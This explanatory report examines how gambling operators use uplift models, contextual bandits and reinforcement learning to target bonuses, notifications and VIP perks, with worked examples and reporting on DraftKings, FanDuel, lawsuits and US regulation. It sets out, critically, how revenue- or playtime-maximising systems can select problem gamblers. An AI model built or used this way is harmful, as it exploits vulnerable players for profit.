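# AI agents in gambling and loot boxes: how systems that maximise engagement affect vulnerable players

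## How gambling and loot boxes make money, and who loses it

Gambling means staking money on an uncertain outcome in the hope of winning more. Companies sell it as casino games such as slots and roulette, bets on sport and racing, and lotteries, and much of it now happens on phones. The market in Great Britain was worth £17.5 billion in the year to March 2026, according to the regulator, the Gambling Commission. Australians lost a record A$36 billion in 2025–26, The Point (2026) reports, and lose more per person than people in any other country. Video game companies run a related business selling loot boxes, which are in-game purchases whose contents depend on chance.

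An online operator can record every bet and deposit, and its software can use those records to choose the game, bonus or message that each customer sees next. Whether these choices help or harm someone who struggles to control their gambling depends a good deal on how the operator earns its money.

### The house edge

Commercial bets pay slightly less than the true odds. On a European roulette wheel, 18 of the 37 pockets are red, and a £1 bet on red wins £1. If a player bet £1 on red for 37 spins and each pocket came up once, they would win £18 and lose £19. This net loss of £1 on £37 staked, or 2.7%, is the house edge, the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average.

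Bookmakers get the same result through the odds they offer. A Sportsbet manager explains in the Australian Communications and Media Authority's *AI and interactive gambling* (2026) that the bookmaker works out the probability of an outcome, then will "apply a margin and sell that price to our customers". The edge can be much larger than in roulette. Connecticut betting shops that took bets on races held elsewhere kept an average of 23.8% of stakes between 1998 and 2022, according to a study by the consultancy Gemini Research for the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services (2024).

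A small edge is easy to underrate, because it applies to every stake and not just to the money a player brings. Take a slot game with a 5% edge, at £1 a spin and 600 spins an hour:

0.05 × £1 × 600 = £30 expected loss per hour

The result of any single hour may be well above or below that figure. The player also doesn't need £600 to place 600 spins, because winnings can be staked again. Someone who deposits £100 and stakes £1 at a time until the money runs out will place 2,000 spins on average (£100 divided by an average loss of 5p per spin), which takes three hours and twenty minutes.

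The operator's income therefore grows with the speed of play and the time spent playing, as well as the stake. If a designer shortens each spin from six seconds to five, the expected loss rises from £30 an hour to £36 at the same price per spin. Bookmakers have a similar reason to like microbets, which are settled within seconds or minutes, such as a bet on the next point in a tennis match. A customer who once placed a single bet on the winner can now place dozens before the match ends.

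Operators also return some money to players as bonuses and free bets. Net gaming revenue is what players lose, minus these bonuses and similar costs. If a player loses £30 and has received £10 in bonuses, the net figure is £20. A bonus is profitable only when it brings in more than it costs, so operators care who receives one, especially in VIP schemes. These schemes offer personal attention, gifts and bonuses to the customers who bet or lose the most.

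Loot box buyers receive virtual items that usually have no official cash value, so there is no payout to compare with the stake and no house edge in the ordinary sense. An extra copy of an item costs the publisher almost nothing. The publisher's income depends on how many boxes people open to get the item they want, and an item that appears in one box in a hundred takes a hundred boxes on average.

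### Why players keep going

In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave food to pigeons for pecking a disc and to rats for pressing a lever, and varied the rule for when the food came. When it came after an unpredictable number of tries, which psychologists call variable-ratio reinforcement, the animals worked fast, hardly paused after a reward, and kept going long after the rewards stopped. Slots and loot boxes pay out in much the same pattern. On an ordinary slot game, each spin has the same chance of winning whatever came before, so a long losing run doesn't make a win more likely, though it can easily feel as if it does.

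A near miss is a losing result that looks almost like a win, such as two jackpot symbols on the line and a third just above it. Unlike a near miss in darts or football, which gives players useful information about their aim, a near miss on a slot machine carries no information about the next spin. Players may still take it as encouragement. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much near misses prolong play.

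Loss chasing means gambling more to win back money already lost. Katherine Sayre described a severe case in the Wall Street Journal article *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* (2024). Kavita Fischer, a psychiatrist in Pennsylvania, gambled away more than $400,000 of her own money in a year, and on some days made a dozen or more deposits into a single app. In the summer of 2023 she turned $750 into $500,000 over six days, enough to clear her debts. She asked several times to withdraw the money, changed her mind each time, and lost nearly all of it within a day. Each further bet carries the same house edge, so chasing adds to the expected loss. In the operator's records, chasing appears as frequent deposits, which are both a warning sign and a source of income.

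### Measuring gambling problems

Researchers in Britain and Australia mostly use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) to tell keen gamblers from those in trouble. Its nine questions cover the past year, including whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose, gone back another day to win back losses, or borrowed money to gamble. Each answer scores from 0 (never) to 3 (almost always), so totals range from 0 to 27. The shares below come from the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain (Annual Report 2025)* (2026), which covered 20,775 adults. The top row is the remainder, including people who do not gamble.

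| PGSI score | Usual meaning | Share of adults in Great Britain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sign of a problem | about 86% |
| 1–2 | Low risk: few problems, little or no harm | 7.8% |
| 3–7 | Moderate risk: some harmful consequences | 3.5% |
| 8 or more | Problem gambling: harm and possible loss of control | 2.4% |

The bands are a convention, not a medical diagnosis, and some researchers use different cut-offs. A 2021 survey in Washington State, for example, counted people as problem gamblers from a score of 5. Results also depend on how a survey is run. Gemini Research point out that people admit to more on paper or online than to a telephone interviewer, and that a questionnaire advertised as a gambling survey attracts heavy gamblers, which inflates the rate. These differences make percentages from different surveys hard to compare.

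People with higher scores tend to have more financial hardship and to gamble more often. The Australian Institute of Family Studies found that 66% of high-risk gamblers had experienced financial hardship, such as going without meals, against 24% of low-risk gamblers. *The association between gambling frequency and risk of harm* reports that, in English and Scottish health surveys, the relative risk of being in the low-risk band rather than scoring 0 was about 15 times as high for people who gambled at least twice a week as for those who gambled once or twice a year. It was about 5 times as high for weekly gamblers but 7 times as high for people who played somewhat less often, perhaps because many weekly gamblers only buy lottery tickets. Causation may run both ways, since people with a gambling problem play more.

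Vulnerable players are people at raised risk of gambling harm. They include people with high PGSI scores, young people and people in financial distress. The PGSI does not directly measure age or financial distress.

### Who loses the money

Most people who gamble lose little. *Across the Bettor-Verse* (Ghaharian et al., 2025) studied the bank transactions of 650,502 British gamblers during 2022. The median gambler lost £95 that year and deposited about 0.5% of their income, while around 3% gambled far more heavily.

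Spears (2026), in *A quarter would trigger the UK's gambling financial risk check, study finds*, describes more recent British research, published in *Public Health*, that used a year of bank records from more than 243,000 gamblers. Median spending was £108, but the mean was just over £1,800 because a small number of people spent very large amounts. About 24% of the gamblers had lost more than £150 in at least one 30-day period, and they accounted for roughly 92% of all the money spent. That works out at about £6,900 a year for each of them and £190 for each of the rest.

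Murphy and Muggleton (2025) note in *Scaling Up the Evidence* that bank records cover all the operators a person uses and do not rely on memory. But the records miss cash, which people with a gambling disorder sometimes use to hide their gambling, and the 2022 data came only from users of a credit-scoring service. Operators and researchers also cannot tell from spending data alone which big spenders are in trouble.

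The Connecticut study tried to find out. Gemini Research wrote to random addresses in the state in 2023, obtained answers from 5,259 adults (a response rate of about 12%), and sorted them with a questionnaire similar in purpose to the PGSI. They classed 1.8% of adults as problem gamblers and estimated how much of the spending on each type of gambling came from them:

| Type of gambling | Share of spending from problem gamblers |
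|---|---|
| Sports betting | 51.0% |
| Casinos (in person) | 36.6% |
| Online casinos | 21.4% |
| Lottery products | 12.4% |
| All legal gambling | 21.5% |

Problem gamblers supply half of sports-betting revenue. They make up 1.8% of all adults, including those who never gamble, and about 2.6% of people who gambled in the past year. Only 10.2% of adults bet on sport, so if every problem gambler did so, they would make up nearly 18% of sports bettors. Revenue is still highly concentrated if half comes from at most 18% of customers, but much less so than if it came from 1.8% of them.

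The 51% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Rachel Volberg, who led the study, told CT Mirror that it is based on what gamblers reported spending, not on operators' accounts. The random sample included only 86 problem gamblers, some of whom presumably never bet on sport, so a few heavy bettors could change the result considerably. The finding that problem gamblers supply far more than their share is much more reliable than the exact percentage.

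Gemini Research attributed a further 49.1% of all gambling revenue to "at-risk" gamblers, who were 4.9% of adults. Its definition of "at-risk" includes people who gamble at very high levels even if they have no other symptoms, so the group's large share of spending is partly a result of how the group was defined.

Operators' own records do not rely on gamblers' memories, but few become public. Sayre saw internal documents from the bookmaker PointsBet, in which VIP sports bettors made up 0.5% of customers and brought in more than 70% of revenue in 2019 and 2020. These figures cover only one company and do not show how many of its VIPs had a gambling problem. The company's description of a good customer suggests that some did not. Staff called him a "Dave", a man of 30 to 45 who earned at least $150,000 a year and bet on about 100 days a year, with an average bet of $500. If he placed one bet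 on each of those days and the bookmaker had a 5% edge, he would expect to lose $2,500 a year, less than 2% of his income. PointsBet called a less desirable customer, whose average bet was under $20, a "Chad", but a Chad on a low wage could be losing money he needed for rent.

High spending and problem gambling overlap because people who lose control of their gambling spend more, and the losses cause much of the harm. According to Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*, academics who analysed 140,000 British accounts at seven operators wrote that earlier research strongly links high spending to harm. But how a loss affects someone depends on what they can afford. In the *Public Health* research, about half of the people above the £150 mark gambled in proportion to their income and spent normally on things like meals out and travel. The others showed patterns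 more consistent with financial risk. Heirene and Newall (2026) therefore treat choosing a spending threshold as a trade-off, since most at-risk gamblers should exceed it and most other people should be able to gamble below it.

### What the software learns from

Predictive AI uses patterns in past data to estimate something unknown, such as the chance that a team will score or that a customer will stop playing. Generative AI responds to a prompt by producing new text, images or speech, such as an advertisement or a chatbot's reply. An AI agent acts towards a goal with little human direction, and may combine prediction and generation. The Australian Communications and Media Authority gives the example of a system that monitors users to pick an audience and then generates a personalised promotion for it.

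Anyone who builds a system that learns from customers' behaviour has to choose its objective, the quantity it is built to increase. For a gambling company, the natural choices are revenue and time played. If a system were built to increase revenue from PointsBet's customers, more than 70% of its reward would come from 0.5% of them. Some of those customers would be like Dave, but the Connecticut results suggest that many would not. What does a system learn when its reward comes largely from people in trouble?

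## How operators decide which players get bonuses

An operator pays for each bonus and can measure how much money it brings in. Typical offers are free bets, free spins on a slot, and extra credit when a customer makes a deposit. Sending them to everybody would waste money, since many customers would have played anyway and some would use the bonus and leave. The operator therefore tries to predict which customers will lose enough extra money to cover the cost.

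### From betting records to an offer

The operator starts with each customer's account record, which holds the time and size of every deposit, stake, win and withdrawal. Software summarises this record as a set of numbers called features, which might include the days since the last bet, the number of deposits in the past week, the average stake and the share of earlier bonuses that the customer used. A model turns the features into a score. The operator then applies a rule to the scores, such as giving a £10 bonus to the top fifth of customers, and a marketing system sends the offers.

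It is hard to measure how much a bonus changes a customer's losses. If a customer receives a bonus on Friday and loses £60 over the weekend, the operator can't see what the same person would have lost without it. Operators usually address this by withholding the offer from some customers at random and comparing the two groups. Suppose 10,000 people who get a £10 bonus lose an average of £48, and 10,000 similar people who get nothing lose an average of £40. The bonus raised losses by £8 per person but cost £10, so the campaign lost money.

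That average may include some customers who lost far more because of the bonus and many who hardly reacted. An uplift model is meant to distinguish them by predicting how much an offer will change each person's behaviour. One common method is to train one model on customers who received the bonus and another on customers who did not. Analysts run both models on the same person's data, and the difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the offer.

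The operator retrains the model on the results of each campaign, which can preserve the model's mistakes. If players with low scores stop receiving offers, the new data contain nothing about how they would have responded, so wrong scores go uncorrected. Operators can avoid this by continuing to send some offers at random.

### What an offer is worth

The calculation behind an uplift model is short:

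value of the offer = expected revenue with the offer − expected revenue without it − cost of the offer

Revenue here means what the player loses before the operator deducts the bonus, since otherwise the formula would count the bonus twice. The result is the expected change in net gaming revenue. Here it is for three invented customers and a £10 bonus:

| Player | Loss without the bonus | Loss with the bonus | Cost | Value to the operator |
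|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20 | £25 | £10 | −£5 |
| B | £60 | £140 | £10 | +£70 |
| C | £500 | £500 | £10 | −£10 |

The operator should send the bonus only to B. C loses far more than B but would do so without a bonus, so sending one to C would waste money. An uplift model can therefore rule out a customer who ranks high on a list of the biggest losers.

The result for A depends on the type of bonus. With a free bet, operators usually pay out the winnings but keep the stake. At even money with a 5% house edge, a bet wins 47.5% of the time, so a £10 free bet costs the operator £4.75 on average. If A reacted to the free bet as they would to £10 in cash, the value would rise from −£5 to +25p and A would qualify too.

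### When this selects vulnerable players

The formula contains no variable for addiction, and B might be a well-paid person who occasionally enjoys a weekend of heavy gambling. The model will favour vulnerable players only if a bonus increases their losses by more, in pounds, than it increases other players' losses, and if the features at least partly indicate which players are vulnerable.

Both conditions are plausible. Someone who chases losses may use up a free bet and then keep betting with their own money, which is what the formula rewards. Frequent deposits, a sign of chasing, are an obvious input for the model. It could learn, without anyone at the company intending or noticing it, that people who deposit many times in a day respond well to bonuses.

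Even then, most bonuses could go to people without a problem. For example, an operator might have 1,000 customers, of whom 50 are vulnerable. If a bonus would pay for itself with 40% of the vulnerable customers and 10% of the others, a perfectly accurate model would select 20 vulnerable customers and 95 others. Vulnerable players would then be 5% of customers but 17% of the people receiving bonuses. The operator could truthfully say that most recipients were not vulnerable, even though vulnerable customers were four times as likely as the others to receive an offer.

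In some situations, the model would also pass over vulnerable players. A bonus cannot much increase the losses of someone who already gambles every pound they can borrow, so the model could leave out people in the worst trouble and select those whose gambling can still grow. Affluent players may also increase their spending by more pounds in response to a bonus, because they have more money.

The value of a bonus depends heavily on the period over which the operator counts revenue. Suppose the bonus raises by 20 percentage points the chance that B has a disastrous month and closes the account for good. If B would otherwise have lost £60 a month for the next 11 months, the operator's expected loss is 20% of £660, or £132, which reduces the value of the offer from £70 to −£62. A model trained on one week's results would leave out this loss and still recommend the bonus. But a longer period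 doesn't reliably protect players, because it also raises the value of a customer who can't stop and keeps losing steadily for years.

The operator can also exclude customers who show signs of harm before the model scores anyone. Doing so reduces revenue whenever those customers would have been profitable, so someone in the company needs the authority to insist on it.

### The DraftKings "elasticity" score

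Companies rarely describe these systems in public. The best account so far is a New York Times investigation of 19 September 2026 into DraftKings, one of the largest American betting companies. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes the investigation's main findings. Tupikova (2026), in *NYT*, dates DraftKings' model to 2023 and says it ranks online casino players by how much they would lose per promotion.

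Jayden Butts, a former data analyst, told the newspaper that data scientists trained the model on historical data and that his job was to test it on real customers. Each week the model used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity". In economics, elasticity measures how strongly demand reacts to a change in price. A bonus makes gambling temporarily cheaper, so an elastic customer plays a lot more in response. DraftKings marked customers with below-average scores as "inelastic" and gave them fewer incentives.

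Butts summed up the test as "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?" If the answer was yes, he said, the company would "open the floodgates". Taken literally, this test is looser than the uplift formula. Player C would pass it, since £500 is more than £10, even though the bonus doesn't change how C plays. The name "elasticity" suggests that the model did measure a change in behaviour. Butts's description doesn't make clear how the model combined the two measures, so we can't tell from it whether the bonuses went mainly to people who were already losing heavily or to people whom a bonus could push into losing more.

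The cut-off at the average may also have excluded most customers. If nine customers score 10 and one scores 210, the average is 30 and only one customer in ten is above it. Gambling losses are very unevenly distributed, and if the elasticity scores were too, the incentives would have gone to a fairly small group. Customers were also scored weekly, so a few days of chasing losses would show up in the next score.

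According to Defector, the model could target the customers most likely to lose their promotional bets. In sports betting, that can mean separating poor bettors from skilled ones. CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* describes how companies give perks to heavy losers and restrict successful customers. But most casino games involve little or no skill. Everyone who plays the same slot faces the same house edge, so ranking casino players by likely losses comes close to ranking them by how much they will gamble. Online casino games provide a third of DraftKings' revenue, even though the company can offer them in only a fraction of the places where it operates.

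Two other former employees told the Times they had warned that this kind of customer targeting could exploit problem gamblers, and that DraftKings told them not to add protections. Former staff also said the company shelved a separate model for predicting gambling harm. If their account is right, DraftKings had considered the risk and chose not to exclude the people most exposed to it.

Lori Kalani, the company's chief responsible gambling officer, replied that the tools are no different from those other businesses use for marketing and finding customers. She also argued that customers "who are betting within their means" are paying for entertainment. She is right that the technique is ordinary. A supermarket uses the same technique when it sends coupons only to shoppers who will buy more because of them.

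The comparison is weaker for customers who have lost control, because a gambler who overreacts to a bonus can lose the rent money, while a shopper who overreacts to a coupon buys too much food. Kalani's defence applies to people who bet within their means, but the score Butts described measures recent activity, not what a customer can afford. Without a separate check on affordability or harm, the model would count an extra $80 from a surgeon and an extra $80 from someone behind on their rent as equally good results.

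In *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising*, Nishar (2026) treats the DraftKings model as one case of a general problem. She repeats the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group she writes for, that governments should ban all advertising based on people's recorded behaviour. Such a ban would stop the bonuses for B without anyone having to decide whether B is vulnerable. It would also stop the supermarket coupons, which is a serious drawback if the harm is mostly confined to products like gambling.

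The testimony comes from former employees describing the company as it was when they worked there, and it does not show how many of the chosen customers had a gambling problem. DraftKings could settle much of this with its own records. *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the company answered questions about AI and its VIP scheme from three Democratic lawmakers in November. It denied targeting likely losers but withheld figures on losses and revenue. The denial and Butts's account could both be true in a narrow sense if the company looked for customers who responded profitably to bonuses, and those customers were the ones who lost. A more useful figure would be the share of bonus money that went to customers who later excluded themselves or triggered the company's own warnings, compared with the share that went to everyone else.

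### Winning back customers who have stopped

Customers who have stopped playing are especially attractive under the uplift formula because they are losing nothing, so any new loss counts as an effect of the offer. Suppose an operator offers a £10 bonus to people who have not bet for two months, none of whom would return without it. One in five returns to use the bonus and loses £100. Per person contacted, the average loss is £20 and the average cost of the bonus is £2, so the operator gains £18. Giving the same bonus to an active customer who would have lost the same amount anyway loses the operator £10.

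Some lapsed customers have lost interest or are waiting for the football season, but others are trying to quit. Scientific American's *How ‘Dark Patterns’ in Sports Betting Apps Keep Users Gambling* makes this point about "limited time" offers of free bets, and lists accounts that are difficult or impossible to close among the features that keep people gambling. Customers who self-exclude clearly instruct the operator to stop, but those who delete the app and resolve never to bet again give no such instruction. In the betting record, two months without a bet look the same whatever the reason.

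In a CBS News report published the day after the Times investigation, a former employee of FanDuel, DraftKings' main rival, said the company used customer data to find people who were taking a break and entice them back. He also said FanDuel did not cut off problem gamblers. Defector quotes him as saying that colleagues would tell him they knew what they should do, "but … we don't want to slow them down from placing a bet".

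Joe Maloney, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, replied that problem gamblers are few and that FanDuel gives customers tools to limit their bets and deposits. CBS News' *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans* reports that both companies likewise say the tools are there to help addicted gamblers slow down. Like Kalani, Maloney added that betting is entertainment and not a way to build wealth.

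A small number of people can still account for much of the money, as the Connecticut figures suggest, so the first part of the reply doesn't settle much. The tools are useful to people who already recognise that they have a problem and want help. But someone who chose to set a deposit limit last month and gets an unrequested free bet today is being helped and tempted by the same company.

The allegation about FanDuel comes from one former employee and is less detailed than Butts's account of the DraftKings score. It doesn't establish whether FanDuel used an uplift model or a simple list of people who had not bet recently. Someone trying to quit would get the same message either way.

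### VIP hosts

Operators also assign an employee, called a VIP host or VIP manager, to the customers who bet the most. Each host looks after a group of these customers, sends them messages, and arranges bonuses and gifts. Customers qualify by how much they bet. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a FanDuel VIP is by definition someone who regularly bets large sums.

This is consistent with the uplift calculation because people like player C, who would lose the money anyway if they stayed, might leave. Suppose a customer loses £5,000 a month and has a 10% chance of stopping or moving to a rival. If a £200 gift halves that chance, it protects 5% of the £60,000 the customer would lose in a year. That is £3,000, or 15 times the cost of the gift. An operator therefore has a good reason to send gifts when a customer seems to be losing interest, but a customer who is trying to quit looks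 much the same.

A lawsuit against DraftKings alleges something close to this. Kavita Fischer, the psychiatrist whose loss chasing Sayre described, emailed her VIP host that she should perhaps "quit gambling completely", but also asked for "some VIP love" in view of her losses, Front Office Sports reports. According to her complaint, the company sent her $500 in casino credits that day. She also says that she told DraftKings about her addiction. Her email gave mixed signals, but a host whose job was to prevent harm rather than keep customers would have responded to the part about quitting instead of the request for a perk.

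FanDuel customer Terry Thompson bet $18.5 million on the platform and lost more than $1.5 million, about 8% of what he staked. Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representatives Paul Tonko and Valerie Foushee described his case in a letter to FanDuel's chief executive, which Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published in August. They write that FanDuel gave Thompson champagne, Super Bowl tickets and invitations to exclusive parties, and that his VIP manager often encouraged him to bet more than he could afford. Thompson took out several mortgages on his home and sold shares in his business.

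In late 2024, when Thompson was deep in debt, FanDuel sent him a video in which the baseball player Bryce Harper wished him a happy Thanksgiving and mentioned his son. The Inquirer, which broke the story, found no evidence that Harper knew about the addiction or had an official partnership with FanDuel. It also found no other case of an active athlete recording a personal message for a sportsbook's VIP, so the video may be unusual. FanDuel had a common reason to send it, though, because a personal favour is hard to refuse and costs little compared with $1.5 million in losses.

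FanDuel says it excludes customers who show "potentially problematic behavior" from its products and promotions. The lawmakers asked what that phrase means in practice, and how many VIPs had received a perk after trying to cut back or close their accounts. They also asked whether FanDuel aims VIP offers at people on a losing streak and whether it trains managers to build personal relationships. On 3 September 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the lawmakers had written again and that FanDuel was reviewing the new letter.

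The eight questions in the August letter don't cover how FanDuel pays its hosts or what revenue targets it sets them, which seems an important omission. A host who earns a bonus on customers' losses has the same objective as a model trained on revenue, but can also see things that the betting record doesn't contain, such as a customer's messages about debt. That knowledge could make a host much better than a model at protecting customers, but it could equally make the host better at keeping them gambling. A host scheme can easily pick up someone in difficulty. In *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*, Pearson and Alcantara (2026) describe how DraftKings invited a reporter to become a VIP after he lost heavily while deliberately betting like a problem gambler.

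### Lawsuits and new rules in the United States

American states license and regulate most gambling themselves, so responses to the DraftKings story have varied. Within a week, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question DraftKings and survey the licensed sportsbooks on their use of AI, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*. Asking only whether a company uses AI will reveal little, since nearly all of them do in some form. The survey would be far more useful if it covered the objective of each model, which customers the company excludes before scoring, and what happened to the people who received the most bonuses.

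In late September a bettor filed a proposed class action against DraftKings in federal court in Boston. If a judge approves, the bettor can sue on behalf of a large group with similar claims. The bettor accuses the company of using customers' data to find the gamblers most likely to lose and then sending them more promotions, according to *Bettor Sues DraftKings, Alleging Its AI Model Steered Promotions to Likely Losers* (Tupikova, 2026). Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* adds that the complaint describes these people as vulnerable. The score that Butts described is much stronger evidence that a gambler is likely to lose than that the gambler is vulnerable. To prove vulnerability, the plaintiff would probably need DraftKings' internal data, which a court can order the company to hand over if the case gets that far.

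Maine's regulator is monitoring the issue. DraftKings denies wrongdoing, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026). Maine has no rule on AI in gambling, and its draft code for online casinos does not add one (Tupikova, *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling*, 2026).

New York has gone furthest. Its Gaming Commission began work on a rule before the DraftKings story broke, and the public consultation ran from 30 March to 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Gaming Commission closes consultation on regulation on responsible gaming practices*. On 9 October the commission formally proposed two rules, neither of which is binding until the commission adopts it. According to Pearson (2026), in *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*, one would bar companies from using AI to customise bonuses or wagers, and the other would make sportsbooks identify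 at-risk bettors by fixed thresholds and check in with them. Tupikova (2026), in *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers*, points out that the ban would apply to every gambling licensee in the state, not just sportsbooks.

Brian O'Dwyer, who chairs the commission, said the industry was "on notice" and might not like the solution if regulators had to find one themselves. A leading advocate of reform told Pearson that the rules were "nothing more" than "the appearance of reform".

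The AI ban would stop an operator from using an uplift model to send the bonus to player B, and the regulator would not need to prove that B is vulnerable. This is the ban's main strength, because neither the operator nor the regulator can reliably tell from betting records who is in trouble. Its effect will depend on what counts as AI. An analyst could write a rule that sends a free bet to anyone who made five deposits last week and has not bet for three days. It would use no machine learning but could reach many of the same people. VIP hosts who choose gifts on their own judgement also seem to fall outside the ban.

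A ban with no exceptions on using AI to customise bonuses could also stop operators from using AI to withhold bonuses from people who show signs of harm, because withholding bonuses is a way of customising them. The fixed thresholds in New York's second rule would partly make up for this, because operators can apply them without a model.

New York is borrowing those thresholds from New Jersey, which has focused on who receives marketing rather than how operators choose the recipients. New Jersey's original proposal listed at least 12 triggers for an account review, including deposits above $10,000 within a set period. It would also have required operators to shield at-risk customers from direct advertising, promotions and event invitations, according to Focus Gaming News' *New Jersey proposes mandatory responsible gaming rules*. A customer could come off the at-risk list after 180 days without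 a trigger. Tupikova (2026), in *New Jersey Makes Online Problem Gambling Triggers Mandatory*, reports that the state adopted a softened version with 10 mandatory triggers in October 2026.

A threshold works best for people who gamble very large sums. Thompson would presumably have crossed a $10,000 deposit threshold many times. Player B, who loses £140 in a month after a bonus, would stay far below it, even if the money was meant for the electricity bill. DraftKings says it already follows the New Jersey thresholds, so copying them into New York's rules may change little at that company. The AI ban could change more, because it applies however much a customer deposits.

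In Congress, Tonko and Blumenthal have sponsored the SAFE Bet Act, which would set national minimum standards for sports betting. It would ban sportsbooks from using AI to track individual customers' betting, tailor promotions to them, or create products such as microbets. Unlike New York's proposal, the bill covers tracking and product design, but it applies only to sports betting. The model that Butts tested, however, was for casino players.

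National rules would matter most for companies that can move customers to a product outside the states' control. FanDuel also runs a prediction market, where people trade contracts on the outcome of events, including sports. The federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates these markets and has so far imposed few limits on them, according to the Inquirer. The lawmakers told FanDuel that its prediction market undermines or bypasses state gambling rules. New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether states have authority over such markets. If they don't, a company could obey New York's ban in its sportsbook and still use a model to choose which of the same customers get a bonus to trade on the same game.

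## How systems choose the next game, bet or message

A customer might get a bonus once a week, but a gambling app has to choose which game or match to put at the top of the screen every time someone opens it. The operator's software also decides when to send a notification and what to put in it. These choices cost almost nothing, and the operator can see within hours whether the customer played, so they are easy to improve by trial and error.

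### Learning by trial

A bandit algorithm learns by trial which of several options earns the most, and picks it more often. It is named after the one-armed bandit, an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to divide their coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better.

A contextual bandit also uses information about the current player. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a repeated round in which the algorithm sees a context, picks an option and receives a reward. In a betting app, a round could work like this:

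1. Observe the player's state, such as the time of day, the last result and the number of deposits today.
2. Pick an action, such as one of several messages. The algorithm usually takes the one with the highest estimated reward, but sometimes tries another at random to keep learning.
3. Measure the reward, such as minutes played in the next 24 hours.
4. Update the estimate for that action in that state.

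The simplest update is a running average:

new estimate = old estimate + (reward − old estimate) ÷ number of trials

If players in some state played for an average of 150 minutes after the first nine messages, and the tenth player plays for 200, the estimate rises to 155 minutes. Real systems have too many states to average each one separately, so they fit a model that predicts the reward from the player's features. One player's response therefore changes what similar players see.

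### A message after a loss

Suppose an operator can message players either straight after a loss or the next morning. The message after a loss adds no playing time for 95% of players and 200 minutes for the other 5%. The morning message adds 4 minutes for each player.

| Policy | Minutes added, 95% of players | Minutes added, 5% of players | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning message to all | 4 | 4 | 4 |
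| Loss message to all | 0 | 200 | 10 |
| Loss message to the 5%, morning message to the rest | 4 | 200 | 13.8 |

A simple bandit, which ignores context, settles on the loss message for everyone because it adds an average of 10 minutes of play per player, compared with 4 for the other message. A contextual bandit can increase playing time further if something in the data identifies the 5% who respond to the loss message, such as a habit of depositing again within minutes of losing. It then learns to send the loss message only to them. On the slot game with an expected loss of £30 an hour, their 200 extra minutes would cost each of them £100 on average.

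The 5% do equally badly under both algorithms. All of the contextual bandit's improvement comes from the other 95%, who now get a message that works on them. In this example, the harm comes from rewarding minutes played, and personalisation does not increase it.

If instead only 1% of players react to the loss message, it adds an average of 2 minutes, so the simple bandit sends everyone the morning message. The contextual bandit still finds the 1% and messages them after they lose. Personalisation is therefore most dangerous for groups too small to change which message works best on average.

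The software developer SoluLab advertises "rescue" free spins, which a casino would send when a model predicts rising "tilt", or reckless play, after a losing streak. SoluLab says the spins would keep customers without encouraging risky behaviour, but its pitch is not evidence that any casino uses them or that they are safe. Staff can also contact customers after losses without using a model. Popular Information's *New lawsuit alleges DraftKings and FanDuel are digital heroin* describes a 2026 complaint by two former gamblers. One of them, Christopher Sage, alleges that when he lost heavily, his FanDuel VIP host texted to commiserate and urged him to keep betting. DraftKings and FanDuel declined to comment.

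### Effects over many sessions

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a bandit model treats each round as separate, with actions affecting the reward but not the next state. This describes gambling poorly, because a message that keeps someone playing until 3 a.m. also affects how tired, indebted or keen to win money back they are the next day.

Reinforcement learning drops this assumption. It values an action by what it brings now and by the state it leads to:

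value of an action = reward now + discount × expected value of the next state

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a notification adds 10 minutes of play today but makes the player 5 percentage points more likely to turn notifications off. If future notifications would have brought 300 minutes of play after discounting, the expected loss is 15 minutes. A bandit rewarded for today's minutes sends the notification, but a reinforcement learning system does not.

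Twitter used this approach for its notifications. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, point out that a system optimised only for immediate results will always send a notification, because the drawbacks appear later. Their system modelled users' behaviour over several days. It sent fewer notifications than the existing system, and users opened a larger share of them while using the platform just as much.

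A gambling operator could get the same benefit while interrupting its customers less often. But, as with bonuses judged over a longer period, this does little for people who can't stop gambling, because they are unlikely to turn notifications off. The system could also favour an action that earns nothing today, such as offering a daily free spin, because it gets people into the habit of opening the app.

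An operator could develop such a system largely from old records. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for choosing the bonuses that a platform pays people to watch adverts. The method learns a model of how users respond and uses it to choose bonuses, allowing for the effect of today's bonus on what users expect tomorrow. Casinos face the same problem when they choose which bonuses to offer players.

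There is little public evidence that casinos use reinforcement learning this way. An anonymous project page, *Marketing Mix for Leading Hospitality Company*, describes a system that learned which free-play offer would bring in the most revenue from each player, and claims a 15% improvement in the return on gaming. Without a named casino or a published method, the claim is very weak evidence. The goal is not new, though. *Measuring the effectiveness of casino bonuses using linear regression models* (Sirge, 2016) used real casino data and much simpler statistics to look for the most profitable type of bonus.

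### What operators have disclosed

The best measured results come from Dream11, a fantasy sports company whose players paid to enter contests. Each player picked a team of real athletes for a single match, and the best entries shared the prize money. *Personalized Contest Recommendation in Fantasy Sports* (Srilakshmi, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company ranked contests for each player. A model trained on about a year of records predicted which contests a player was most likely to join. Its inputs included the average and highest entry fees the player had recently paid and the prizes they had won.

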